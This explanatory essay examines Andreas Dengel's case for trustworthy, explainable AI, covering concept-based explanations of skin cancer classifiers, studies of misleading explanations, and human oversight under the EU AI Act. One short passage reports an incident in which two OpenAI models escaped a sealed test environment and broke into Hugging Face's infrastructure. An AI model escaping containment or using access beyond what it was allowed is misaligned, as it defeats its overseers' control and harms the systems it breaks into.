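# Andreas Dengel on trustworthy and explainable AI

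## Who Andreas Dengel is and why he says AI must earn trust

Andreas Dengel is a German computer scientist and executive director of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Kaiserslautern, where he heads the Smart Data and Knowledge Services research department. He is also a professor at the city's university, RPTU. He argues publicly that when AI is used where mistakes do serious harm, as in medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, people must be able to understand and check its decisions.

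### From scanned pages to DFKI

Dengel worked for much of his career on document analysis, which tries to make computers process scanned letters as an office clerk would. A scan is a grid of light and dark dots, so software has to find the blocks of text, recognise the characters and then work out which of them matter, such as the amount due on an invoice. Table.Media's *Andreas Dengel* (2021), a portrait from a German news service, dates his start to 1985, with a dissertation for Siemens on this problem. His official profile, DFKI's *Prof. Dr. Prof. h.c. Andreas Dengel*, gives slightly later dates, with freelance work at Siemens in 1986 and 1987 and a doctorate from the University of Stuttgart in 1989. In 1993 he became both a professor in Kaiserslautern and a scientific director at DFKI. He has led the Kaiserslautern site since 2008.

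In an autobiographical account for the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR), Dengel describes how his group combined knowledge-based methods with pattern recognition. Knowledge-based methods use facts and rules that someone has written down, such as "the figure beside the word 'total' is the sum due". Pattern recognition learns from examples. Anyone can read a written rule and object to it, but a trained recogniser contains only a mass of numbers, which can't be checked that way. Dengel's argument about trust concerns this difference. Deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, is a form of pattern recognition, and Dengel also set up DFKI's competence center for it.

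DFKI, founded in 1988, is a non-profit public-private partnership. According to *How AI orients to the real world*, a 2026 issue of its magazine, it has 29 research areas and gets its funding from public sources and industrial contracts. The federal research ministry, five German states and several technology companies have seats on its board. DFKI has a stake in the question because it does research for companies that might have to pass tests of trustworthy AI, and it would gain work if such tests became common. Dengel's argument could still be right, but his position at DFKI is not a reason to accept it.

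### Four words that people mix up

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system, whether or not that reliance is justified. Trustworthiness refers to the properties that justify it, such as reliability, robustness, fairness and transparency. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's data, design, purpose and limits. Explainability is the degree to which people can get understandable reasons for a particular output.

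Suppose four hospitals each buy a program that judges from a photograph whether a mole is cancerous. Doctors at the first hospital trust their program because a famous professor praised it, although it is often wrong, gives no reasons and comes from a maker who discloses nothing. The second program is trustworthy on its record, having proved right through years of careful trials, but its maker keeps the workings secret, it gives no reasons, and the doctors ignore it. Some people would not call a secret system trustworthy, which is part of the dispute below. The third program is transparent. Its maker publishes everything, including the fact that it fails on dark skin, so nobody uses it, and it gives no reasons for its verdicts. The fourth program is explainable, because it points to an irregular streak whenever it raises an alarm and any doctor can follow that reason. But most of its alarms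 are false, its maker publishes nothing, and the staff now ignore it.

### What he has said, and when

Table.Media published its portrait of Dengel on 19 October 2021 under a headline warning readers not to overestimate artificial intelligence. The headline is an editor's wording, so it is weak evidence of what Dengel thought. The warning now looks outdated as a claim about what AI can do. In 2026 Dengel wrote that AI is faster and more productive than people at many tasks and, depending on one's perspective, may already be more intelligent in many respects. The warning holds up better as advice not to rely on a system beyond what someone has checked.

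Dengel's next statement came on 24 November 2023, when the German government's initiative MISSION KI, which develops a voluntary quality standard for AI, announced that it would open a center in Kaiserslautern with DFKI. In the announcement, acatech's *Mission KI* (2023), Dengel named two aims. One was to make research "anschaulich und begreifbar" (vivid and graspable) and discuss AI with all parts of society, to create a broad basis of trust in the technology. The other was to develop methods of quality assurance and make them fit for practical use. DFKI's English version, *MISSION KI*, gives the same two aims. The aims are separate projects, and the first is the source of his second argument, discussed below.

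Dengel's main argument appears in *Trustworthy AI*, a 2025 DFKI article about the institute's projects. He said that in critical fields such as diagnostics and autonomous vehicles, "AI models must make comprehensible and verifiable decisions". He added that science and industry close the gap between technical development and regulation by specifying test criteria together.

In November 2025 he applied the point to medicine. He said in *AI as a Transformer*, another issue of DFKI's magazine, that a doctor needs an understandable explanation of why a system recommends a therapy and what side effects to expect, and that the real added value comes only when the doctor understands the decision. The same issue has a joint interview with Dengel and DFKI's chief executive, Antonio Krüger. Dengel talked about close contact with users and moving research into companies, and Krüger was the one who brought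 up trust.

Dengel's fullest statement on advanced AI is a 2026 opinion piece, *The real challenge of artificial intelligence lies beyond the singularity*. Riemer and Peter (2026) report in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast on 25 July that we are now "in the singularity". The singularity is the hypothetical point at which AI improves itself so quickly that humans can no longer keep track. Dengel treats it as a long-term possibility and suggests that Altman's words also serve to attract investors before a planned stock market listing. He thinks AI still lacks continuous learning and causal thinking, among other things, and that humans are still the ones who develop better AI. This view is the part of the piece most likely to become outdated, because he grants that AI already writes software and supports research, and his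 view will be less accurate as more of that work goes into building the next model.

The rest of the piece depends less on forecasts. Dengel writes that AI systems can talk about ethics but do not experience the consequences of their actions or bear responsibility for them. An agent built for efficiency can make excellent local decisions and still push society in a bad direction, because efficiency, fairness, legality and sustainability are different goals that sometimes conflict. He would therefore prefer an AI that presents several perspectives, shows where goals conflict, quantifies its uncertainty and simulates consequences, while people or democratically legitimate institutions make the decision. To build such a system, he wants to combine several ingredients, including knowledge graphs (networks of explicitly recorded facts) and written social norms, which would apply the old pairing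 from document analysis on a much larger scale.

In the piece, Dengel does not discuss AI systems that get around the people testing them, which is a real gap given how much weight he puts on testing. He also does not mention an incident that Riemer and Peter recall, which OpenAI disclosed days before Altman's remark. Two of OpenAI's models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models.

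### The main argument, premise by premise

Dengel states the conclusion and something close to the third premise below. The first two are a reconstruction from his examples.

1. In fields such as diagnosis and driving, a wrong decision can cost someone their health or life.
2. Nobody can responsibly rely on decisions in such fields that people cannot comprehend or check.
3. Science and industry can together specify criteria for testing whether a system is good enough.
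4. So systems in these fields should have to meet such criteria.

Hardly anyone will dispute the first premise, but it can also support using an opaque program. If an opaque program misses fewer tumours than a comprehensible one, insisting on the comprehensible one also harms patients' health. In the statements above, Dengel gives no rule for how much accuracy he would give up. Holger Hermanns, a computer scientist at Saarland University, gave a partial answer in an interview with Barbara Steffen (Hermanns and Steffen, in *Let's Talk AI with Holger Hermanns*). He said that machine-learned systems are extremely good at optimising for the average case, and that where this is not enough, strict rules have to protect the people the system serves badly. A program with the best overall score may make most of its mistakes on one group of patients, so hospitals need test results for each group, which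 they can get without understanding any of the program's individual decisions.

The "or" in the second premise can be read in two ways. On the weaker reading, nobody should rely on decisions that people can neither comprehend nor check. That seems right, but a system could meet that standard through checking alone. Dengel asks for decisions that are both comprehensible and verifiable, so he needs the stronger claim that checking without comprehension is not enough.

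There are counterexamples to the stronger claim. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts, and they were not irresponsible to do so, because they could see its results. Another counterexample is DFKI's own project VeryHuman, which Dengel's colleague Christoph Lüth presents in the 2025 article. Researchers in the project build a mathematical model of how a humanoid robot walks and use it to prove that the robot will move safely and stably. Someone standing next to the robot can benefit from that proof without understanding any of it.

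Dengel could start his reply by noting that proofs and tests both have limits. A proof needs an exact statement of what counts as safe. Engineers can write one for a walking robot, but nobody has a formula for "this mole is cancerous". Tests cover only the conditions they include. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule in the trial and in the clinic, but an image classifier will have to process images from cameras and patients that its testers never saw. A manufacturer can also design a product to pass the test, so people who look only at results may be misled. Hermanns cites the diesel scandal, in which carmakers misused engine software on a massive scale with no AI involved. He said the German authority responsible could measure exhaust, but its experts knew little about analysing software.

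This is a strong reply, but the diesel case only shows that inspectors need access to the inside of a system, which is transparency. Dengel asks for something slightly different, which is that each user gets a reason for each output.

The 2026 opinion piece contains a better basis for explainability, although Dengel does not use it this way. If a machine bears no responsibility, a person has to. A doctor who answers for a treatment owes the patient a reason, and "the software is usually right" is a poor one when this patient may be the exception. An explanation gives the doctor a chance to notice if the program has reacted to, say, a ruler next to the mole. The argument works wherever a person approves each decision. It works much less well for driving, Dengel's other example, since nobody reviews a car's decision to brake before it brakes. An explanation can help investigators after a crash,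 but before one, people must rely almost entirely on verification.

An explanation can be comprehensible and still be wrong. Sebastian Vollmer, who heads another DFKI department, and his team call one form of this problem "X-hacking". Many models reach about the same accuracy on the same data but give quite different explanations for their results. Software that automatically tries out many models can then pick the one whose explanation suits its user, much as a careless scientist tries one statistical analysis after another until one looks significant. According to DFKI, the team recommends showing the whole range of explanations that comparable models give and documenting every step of the selection. This supports Dengel's "and", because it means someone has to verify the explanations too.

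The third premise raises the suspicion that companies will set the criteria for judging their own products. The usual defence is that they know best how their products fail, and the group that MISSION KI assembled in 2023 did include testing and standards organisations such as TÜV AI Lab, as well as the consultancy PwC. Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the third premise alone, because people can agree on criteria without anyone being required to meet them, and the MISSION KI standard is voluntary. Dengel seems to recognise this, since he wrote in 2026 that technical solutions are not sufficient without a regulatory framework and pointed to the EU AI Act.

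### The second argument: showing and discussing

According to the 2023 statement, people will come to trust AI if researchers show them what it can do and discuss it openly with them, and such trust is worth having. Christoph Maerz, who heads DFKI's competence center for generative AI, made a stronger claim in a June 2025 newspaper article, republished by DFKI as *How AI is changing our relationship with truth and information*. He wrote that trust arises *only* when scientists actively explain how AI works and cooperate with the media and society. Taken literally, that is false, because people also trust an app when a celebrity recommends it, which is Hermanns's example of trust without any good reason.

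Hermanns also questions whether explaining AI makes people trust it. He told Steffen that some studies suggest people trust computer systems more than they trust other people, and that explanations do not necessarily help. Put simply, people trust a system more when it is mysterious, and their trust declines once they understand how it works. If that is true of visitors to a showroom in Kaiserslautern, explaining AI well could reduce their trust rather than build it as Dengel hopes.

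His deeper objection is to making trust the goal. Because trust is subjective, he thinks it more worthwhile to aim for trustworthiness, which is a sign that trust would be justified. Dengel spoke of a broad basis of trust in AI as a "key technology", but it is hard to see why anyone should want that for its own sake. A sensible patient would trust a good diagnostic program and distrust a bad one. acatech said the quality seal would let people use AI with a feeling of safety and make AI applications easier to market, but a feeling of safety helps sales whether or not the product is safe.

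In Dengel's defence, he named quality assurance in the same statement, so he was not proposing to raise trust without changing the systems. He also spoke of a participatory discussion, which can leave people with objections. If visitors learn how a diagnostic program fails and trust it less afterwards, that would be a setback for Dengel's stated goal but a success by Hermanns's standard, provided the program really is unreliable. The case for openness is much stronger if DFKI is prepared to count that outcome as a success. Hermanns puts some hope in education, since more competent people may have better grounds for their trust or mistrust, though he allowed that he might be overestimating our capabilities.

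## How Dengel's research group makes image classifiers explain themselves

Dengel wants AI decisions to be comprehensible, and his research group has developed this idea in most detail for skin cancer classifiers. These are neural networks that sort magnified photographs of skin lesions into classes such as melanoma, the most dangerous skin cancer, and nevus, an ordinary mole. A network passes each image through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers a layer produces are called its activations, and the last layer produces a score for each class. A doctor can interpret the scores but not the activations behind them.

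### Why a heat map is not enough

A heat map colours the parts of a photograph that most affected the network's output. This works well for cars, because if the map highlights the headlights, we can guess that the network responds to headlights. On a mole, the map usually highlights some part of the mole, where a dermatologist would already be looking. That part may contain an overlapping grid of brown lines, a few dots and a bluish haze, which the map can't separate. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers using Concept Activation*, Lucieri, Malik, Dengel and colleagues (2020) gave this overlap as a reason why heat maps suit skin images badly. They added that a heat map covers only one image, so it doesn't show how the network treats melanomas in general.

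Dermatologists already have terms for the patterns they see in skin lesions. Irregular streaks at the edge of a lesion suggest melanoma, as does a blue-whitish veil, a bluish patch under a whitish haze. A regular grid of pigmented lines suggests a harmless mole. If researchers could find something in the network that corresponds to "irregular streaks" and show that it raises the melanoma score, a doctor would have a reason for the score in familiar terms.

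### Concept activation vectors, step by step

Been Kim and colleagues invented a method for this, and Dengel's group adapted it to skin lesions. For irregular streaks it goes as follows.

1. Collect photographs in which experts have marked irregular streaks, and others in which they found none.
2. Run all of them through the network and record the activations at one chosen layer. Each photograph becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation.
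3. Fit a linear classifier, which is a flat boundary that separates the two groups of points as well as a flat boundary can.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the photographs with streaks. This is the concept activation vector, $v_C$.
5. For any photograph $x$, compute how fast the score for a class $k$ changes when the activations move a tiny step along that vector.

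If $f(x)$ stands for the activations and $h_k$ for the rest of the network, which turns activations into a score for class $k$, the rate of change in step 5 is the directional derivative

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v_C$$

The concept score is the share of a class's images for which this derivative is positive. With $X_k$ as the set of images in class $k$,

$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

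Suppose, using invented numbers, that the layer has only two activations and the boundary is the line $3a_1 + 4a_2 = 10$. The vector at right angles to it is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. For one melanoma photograph, the melanoma score rises by 2 per unit of the first activation and falls by 0.5 per unit of the second. The derivative along the scaled vector is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so this photograph counts as positive. For another photograph the two rates are −1 and 0.5, which gives −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so it isn't positive. If eight out of ten melanoma photographs are positive, the concept score is 0.8.

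The score ignores the size of the derivative, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 5. The derivative describes how the network would react to slightly more streakiness, whether or not the photograph has any streaks. For both reasons, a score of 0.8 does not mean that streaks make up 80% of the decision.

### The 2020 skin lesion study

Lucieri and colleagues used an existing classifier instead of training their own. It came from RECOD, a laboratory at the University of Campinas in Brazil, whose entry was the best at recognising melanoma in part of a 2017 competition. That entry combined seven networks. The study examined one of them, which was trained on 9,640 images to distinguish nevi (moles), melanomas and seborrheic keratoses (harmless wart-like growths).

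The concepts came from two public image collections with expert labels, PH² (200 images) and derm7pt (823 images used). The concepts covered pigment networks, streaks, dots and globules, regression structures (whitish areas or fine grey-blue dots), blue-whitish veils, asymmetry and the presence of three or more colours. The team trained each concept classifier 20 times on different samples. As a check, they trained 50 vectors on images with random labels and tested whether the real concepts' scores differed significantly from those of the random vectors.

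On derm7pt, every concept classifier beat the random baseline. On PH², many were close to it, probably because some concepts appeared in only 25 to 40 images, and the team left out classifiers with an accuracy below 55%. The team plotted the concept scores as bars and based its conclusions on whether they were above or below 0.5. As expected from textbook dermatology, atypical pigment networks, irregular streaks, irregular dots and globules, regression structures and blue-whitish veils scored above 0.5 for melanoma and below it for nevi, while typical networks and regular dots showed the opposite pattern.

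The concept scores for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth, looked much like those for melanoma, a deadly tumour, except on pigment networks. The scores therefore give little idea of how the classifier tells the two apart, which a doctor would want to know. The difference may lie in the size of the effects, which the scores don't measure, or in features that nobody labelled.

Lucieri and colleagues acknowledged that they had few examples of some concepts and that the labels were partly subjective, because dermatologists often disagree about what they see. The researchers also wanted a method that could find concepts without expert labels.

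### ExAID: adding maps and sentences

Two years later the group built these vectors into ExAID, a tool for doctors that Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2022) described as a proof of principle. ExAID detects which concepts are present in each photograph, then locates each one by covering one patch of the image after another with a blurred spot and recording how much the concept's score changes. A set of rules then turns the results into a sentence that distinguishes moderate from strong evidence and lists concepts that count against the diagnosis after the word "despite".

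In one example, the network wrongly classified a melanoma as a nevus, but the explanation listed streaks, irregular dots and a blue-whitish veil after "despite". A doctor who read that would probably look again. This is the strongest argument for the approach, because the explanation is useful when the diagnosis is wrong.

The team trained a new network for the tool and tested it on six image sets. They measured its diagnoses by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher melanoma score than a randomly chosen nevus. The AUC was 0.85 or higher on five sets and 0.70 on the sixth, ISIC 2017, which contained many images with a kind of artefact that the team had removed from the training data. The concept detectors did much worse. Their F1 scores, which reflect both false alarms and misses, are below. A perfect detector would score 100, and guessing scores about 50 or less.

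| Concept | derm7pt and PH² | ISIC 2016 | ISIC 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 78.7 | no labels | 50.4 |
| Blue-whitish veil | 71.7 | no labels | no labels |
| Streaks | 70.9 | 56.5 | 51.8 |
| Dots and globules | 63.1 | 53.0 | no labels |
| Regression structures | 59.4 | no labels | no labels |

On ISIC 2016, the diagnoses were very good, with an AUC of 0.92, but the detectors for the two concepts that the team could check did only a little better than chance. A hospital could therefore get a program that diagnoses well but explains badly, and could not tell this from its record of correct diagnoses. Lucieri and colleagues attribute the weak concept results mainly to differences in labelling standards. If they are right, the detectors may be better than these results suggest, but a doctor trained to different standards would also disagree with the explanations. The maps also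 usually highlighted slightly different regions from the ones experts had marked, although the highlighted regions were often plausible.

Doctors helped to build ExAID but did not test it. Stephan Alexander Braun, a dermatologist at the university hospitals in Münster and Düsseldorf, co-wrote the paper, and DFKI credits both dermatology departments with support. The paper leaves evaluation by medical experts to future work, so it contains no evidence that the tool improves doctors' diagnoses.

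### Finding concepts without labels

Dengel's group has since tried to do without expert labels. *Discovering Concept Directions from Diffusion-based Counterfactuals via Latent Clustering*, published by Varshney, Lucieri and colleagues in November 2025, starts from the network's decisions instead. An image generator alters a photograph until its classification changes, for example from nevus to melanoma. A second program compresses the original and altered versions into lists of numbers, and subtracting one list from the other gives the direction of the change. The team did this for thousands of photographs and grouped similar directions. The average of each group is a candidate concept, and people can see what it looks like by applying it to new photographs.

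Applying the six directions presented in the paper raised the probability of the intended class in 70% to 85% of test images. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a random change might do so about half the time, and the team derived the directions from images made to change this classifier's output. The concept scores ranged from 0.64 to 1.00.

The directions are harder to interpret. The one for melanoma darkens the centre of the lesion and turns it purplish, but pink and purple tints also appeared for other diseases. Varshney and colleagues suggest that the tints may come from the image generator, from colour patterns that the classifier learned or from real signs of disease. They found no reliable direction for ordinary moles and left checks by clinicians to later work. Unlike the older method, this one isn't limited to features that experts have labelled, so it can find some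 that they can't name.

### Does the explanation match the network?

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) follows Jacovi and Goldberg in distinguishing an explanation's plausibility (how far it convinces a reader) from its faithfulness (how far it reflects the model's reasoning). Much of the 2020 study's argument relies on agreement with medical textbooks, which is evidence of plausibility.

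Irregular streaks are a sign of melanoma, so a set of photographs with streaks will normally contain more melanomas than a set without. The linear classifier may then find a direction that partly represents melanoma rather than streaks. Moving along it would raise the melanoma score even if the network ignored streaks. The comparison with random labels doesn't rule this out, because random labels have no connection with melanoma. *Open problems in mechanistic interpretability* makes the more general point that concept classifiers detect correlations in the activations rather than causes. A network might also respond to both streaks and a ruler beside the mole, and testing only for streaks would not reveal the ruler's effect.

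The best reply is that the method goes beyond the linear classifier and takes a derivative, which comes from the network's own arithmetic and so measures a real sensitivity to something. Researchers could narrow down what that is by comparing moles with and without streaks that have the same diagnosis. They can also change the image and see whether the output changes too, as Varshney and colleagues did. I think this answers the charge that concept explanations are mere storytelling, but anyone who offers a particular explanation still has to show that it is correct.

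Dengel's group acknowledges how hard that proof is. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review Dengel co-authored, covers 362 publications on measuring the quality of explanations and sorts their measures into 41 groups. Only six of the groups had direct support in the literature for concept explanations, and only two for explanations in natural language. Few measures came with a threshold for what counts as good. The review also warns against judging explanations by eye, because when one looks odd, either the network or the explanation method may be at fault, and a viewer can't tell which.

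### When a convincing explanation misleads

Dembinsky and colleagues also note that people tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured how much harm this can do. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from moles with help from an AI that was right on ten out of twelve images. Some saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or reasons written by a language model. The table shows how the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

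| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written reasons helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. Overall, they helped more than they hurt. On these figures, people do better with written reasons than with the prediction alone whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. That threshold counts a missed melanoma the same as a false alarm, which it shouldn't. But people gained by following the AI more closely. Dengel wants explanations so that people can check decisions, and here the most persuasive explanation made people worse at catching errors.

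The 153 primary care doctors in a second experiment were better at resisting the AI's mistakes, even when it gave written reasons, although they had the harder task of naming the disease themselves. Yet their accuracy improved most when they saw the prediction alone, so adding explanations brought no further gain in accuracy. Both groups did worse on the AI's mistakes if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. This matters for ExAID, which offers a suggested diagnosis while the doctor is examining the photograph. Its developers wrote that the neutral design keeps users from being biased towards the suggestion, but they didn't test that. Hiding the suggestion until the doctor has settled on a diagnosis would be a simple precaution.

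One point in defence of concept explanations is that the written reasons in this experiment did not come from the classifier's activations. A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote them to fit the prediction, so it produced reasons for wrong predictions too. ExAID, by contrast, can list evidence against its own diagnosis. Some favourable evidence also comes from specialists using a similar system from another group. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 eye-tracking study, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each. Explanations in dermatological terms raised their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, by 2.8 percentage points over the same kind of help without explanations. This is a small gain, roughly one more correct answer in every 36 images. An earlier study with 116 clinicians, *Dermatologist-like explainable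 AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), found that explanations raised dermatologists' trust and confidence, which is a benefit only if the system is trustworthy.

Newer systems combine the two kinds of explanation. *Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (2025) describes a tool from another group that detects skin concepts and has a language model write the report. Three dermatologists rated its interpretability highly. Given what Xu and colleagues found, a better test would be to give doctors reports on wrong diagnoses and count how many of the errors they catch.

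### Language models need something more

Concept activation vectors suit a program with a few fixed classes. A language model that recommends a therapy produces hundreds of words, and no single score represents the recommendation. Researchers can compute a derivative for the next word, but that doesn't explain the whole answer. They can easily ask the model for its reasons, but the reply may just be more plausible text. One way to test such a reply is to change the input and check whether the stated reasoning changes along with the answer.

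The underlying idea applies to language models better than the procedure does. In a lecture, Jin (2026) presents the assumption that concepts are directions in a network's activations as central to the field. Researchers can therefore look for a concept by comparing texts with and without it, much as Dengel's group did with photographs, but they face the same problem of correlation.

Simon Ostermann, a computational linguist at DFKI, uses mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska (2025) describes as reverse engineering the algorithms inside a neural network. This research is his and his colleagues', not Dengel's. In an interview in DFKI's *Vertrauenswürdige KI und Sprachtechnologie* (2024), he said his team was investigating whether language models can learn complex rules or only reproduce facts. They also want to find out where a model stores knowledge and which components produce a given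 behaviour. He pointed to studies that had traced sexist behaviour to specific components, which engineers can switch off to suppress the behaviour.

Switching a component off is a stronger test than finding a correlation, because the model's behaviour should change if the explanation is right. But the result is mainly useful to engineers. A doctor who wants to know why a model recommends one drug over another for a particular patient would learn little from a list of components. Someone would still have to translate the list into medical reasons and check the translation.

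## Human oversight, data quality and testing under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns part of what Dengel wants into law. Its strictest duties concern high-risk systems, which can seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights. A skin cancer classifier sold as a medical device will normally count as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, and some fall on the deployer, such as a hospital that uses it. The high-risk duties don't apply directly to self-driving cars, Dengel's other example, but the European Commission has to take those duties into account when it writes safety rules for vehicles.

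The high-risk duties are not in force yet. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them on 27 July 2026. For stand-alone systems, such as software that assesses job applicants or borrowers, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to a table from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. Until then, a skin cancer program has to satisfy medical device law but not the AI Act's high-risk duties.

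In his 2026 opinion piece, Dengel wrote that the Act has set clear rules for developing and using AI since August 2026. That is true of some parts of the Act, but not of the duties that matter most for diagnosis.

### Data

Article 10 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers the data that providers use to train and test a high-risk system. Providers must keep track of where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned them. They must also look for gaps and for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

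A dataset can do well on one of these points and badly on another. For example, ten thousand perfectly labelled photographs from one clinic may include hardly any of dark skin. To find out whether a program fails on some ethnic groups, a provider needs to know the patients' ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The Omnibus makes this easier by extending the legal basis for processing data to detect bias (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

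Dengel showed a slide headed "Gute Daten sind Grundvoraussetzung" (good data are a basic requirement) at a health conference in July 2023 (*KI im Gesundheitswesen*, 2023). His example was software that outlines living cells in microscope images to help researchers develop drugs. He criticised EVICAN, a public image collection, for its poor image quality, incomplete labels and average of only 5.7 cells per image. DFKI and the laboratory supplier Sartorius therefore built their own collection, LIVECell, which has 5,239 images and more than 1.6 million labelled cells.

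The slides also show how much work good data takes. An expert needs about 46 seconds to outline one cell, so outlining all of LIVECell at that speed would take one person more than ten years of full-time work. Dengel's group developed a method that learns from a few marked points instead of full outlines, which makes labelling over five times faster. LIVECell has better labels than EVICAN but covers only eight kinds of cell, compared with EVICAN's thirty. The slides don't cover which patients are missing from medical data, although this is probably the most important part of Article 10 for a diagnostic program.

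### Transparency

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider has to supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. The instructions have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a provider could probably comply with an opaque classifier if the instructions were thorough enough.

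Dengel wants more than that. Another of his 2023 slides is headed "Entscheidungen müssen transparent sein" (decisions must be transparent), and the slides after it present his group's explanations of skin cancer diagnoses. He used "transparent" to mean explainable, whereas Article 13 is mostly about the system as a whole.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. The right covers most stand-alone systems but not medical devices. Someone refused a loan by a bank on the advice of an AI system will be able to demand an explanation under this article, but a patient whose doctor removes a mole on such advice will not.

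### Who makes the final decision

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which includes the Omnibus changes, this applies throughout the period of use. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it
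- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output, or not use the system at all
- stop the system

A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Dengel goes further than the EU AI Act, which does not require a person to make every decision. He wants the actual decision to stay with people or democratically legitimate institutions, because he considers choosing goals political rather than technical. Companies see opportunities, researchers see uncertainties and lawyers see risks. Their disagreements slow decisions down, but he thinks they also protect a society from going wrong all at once.

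This is a good argument about goals, but a doctor who examines a mole is not choosing society's goals. That choice comes earlier, when someone decides how many harmless moles it is worth cutting out to avoid missing one melanoma. This decision sets the score at which the program raises an alarm. Dengel's argument supports giving patients, doctors and health authorities a say in it. The argument is a much weaker reason to require a human to confirm each alarm. For that, he would need to argue separately that somebody has to bear responsibility.

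### An overseer who only signs

People may approve whatever the machine recommends, and the experiments by Xu and colleagues suggest that doctors can do this too. A hospital can therefore have a doctor sign every diagnosis and still have very little oversight.

Researchers from eleven countries discussed this problem at a seminar in summer 2025, to which DFKI's center for trusted AI, CERTAIN, contributed expertise. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Oversight of AI, can it work?* (2025) reports their view that having a human in the process is not enough. Overseers must be prepared for the task, able to monitor the system and intervene, and able to reduce the risks substantially, or they may just become scapegoats. The participants concluded that effective oversight is possible but "by no means trivial".

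They also asked how to prevent oversight from creating more risks than it removes. For example, suppose a program judges 1,000 moles and gets 50 wrong. A doctor who reviews the results corrects 20 of those errors but also overrules 19 of the 950 correct verdicts, so the total falls only from 50 errors to 49. The review might still be worthwhile if the doctor mostly catches missed melanomas and mostly adds false alarms, but nobody can tell without counting both the errors corrected and the errors added.

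A hospital could measure how many of the program's errors a doctor catches by including cases with known answers in the doctor's training, some of which the program got wrong. If the doctor catches few of the errors, the hospital can allow more time per case or hide the program's suggestion at first. Article 14 sets no minimum score for overseers, so a provider could meet it on paper by supplying a good override button, even if nobody uses it.

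The seminar's other example was the robotaxi. Nobody in the car makes decisions. Staff in a control center watch several cars at once and intervene when something goes wrong. This can count as human oversight, but the car still makes nearly all the decisions. For driving, this oversight is a more realistic aim than Dengel's wish to leave the actual decision to people.

### MISSION KI and TrustifAI

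An engineer can't tell what to measure from words such as "sufficiently representative" and "effectively". The German government gave MISSION KI 32 million euros, partly to develop criteria that companies could test. The project ran from May 2023 to December 2025. The 2023 plan was to develop common standards and base a voluntary German seal of quality on them. The announcement by Fraunhofer IAIS (2023), one of the research institutes involved, had "Gütesiegel" (seal of quality) in its title. MISSION KI also planned two centers, in Kaiserslautern and Berlin.

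DFKI's part was the project TrustifAI. According to DFKI's *TrustifAI* page, the institute took on three jobs: developing quality criteria and test methods, particularly for high-risk systems, trying them on medical applications, and running the Innovation and Quality Center (IQZ) in Kaiserslautern. For the first job, DFKI planned two pieces of software. One recommends techniques to developers while they are building a system, and the other measures how trustworthy the system is. The five applications are:

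- detecting skin cancer in magnified photographs
- spotting possible problems with inserting a breathing tube before an operation, using video
- supporting decisions about tumour treatment
- forecasting demand for ambulances
- training therapists in outpatient psychotherapy clinics

In 2024, DFKI's magazine described the last one as improving treatment plans for psychiatric patients, a rather different task with higher risk. The project page gives no results for any of the five, so it offers no evidence yet that the tests find faults ordinary development would miss.

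The IQZ opened in September 2024. Hannover Messe's *New institution pushes the pace for "AI Made in Germany"* (2024) reports that it first focused on healthcare, partly because the region has many medical and pharmaceutical companies. The IQZ advises small companies and founders on choosing open-source test tools, building quality checks into development and working out which of the Act's risk categories their product falls into, and also offers advice tailored to a company's needs. On DFKI's *Innovation & Quality Center Kaiserslautern* page, Dengel invites small companies and founders to use it as a platform to "develop and test AI applications".

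The Berlin center was a hands-on public exhibition. At its opening, visitors could have an app examine their moles, but heise online's *Mission trust* noted that there was no information about where the pictures went. This was an odd omission for an exhibition meant to build trust, and a small notice would have fixed it.

### From a value to a grade

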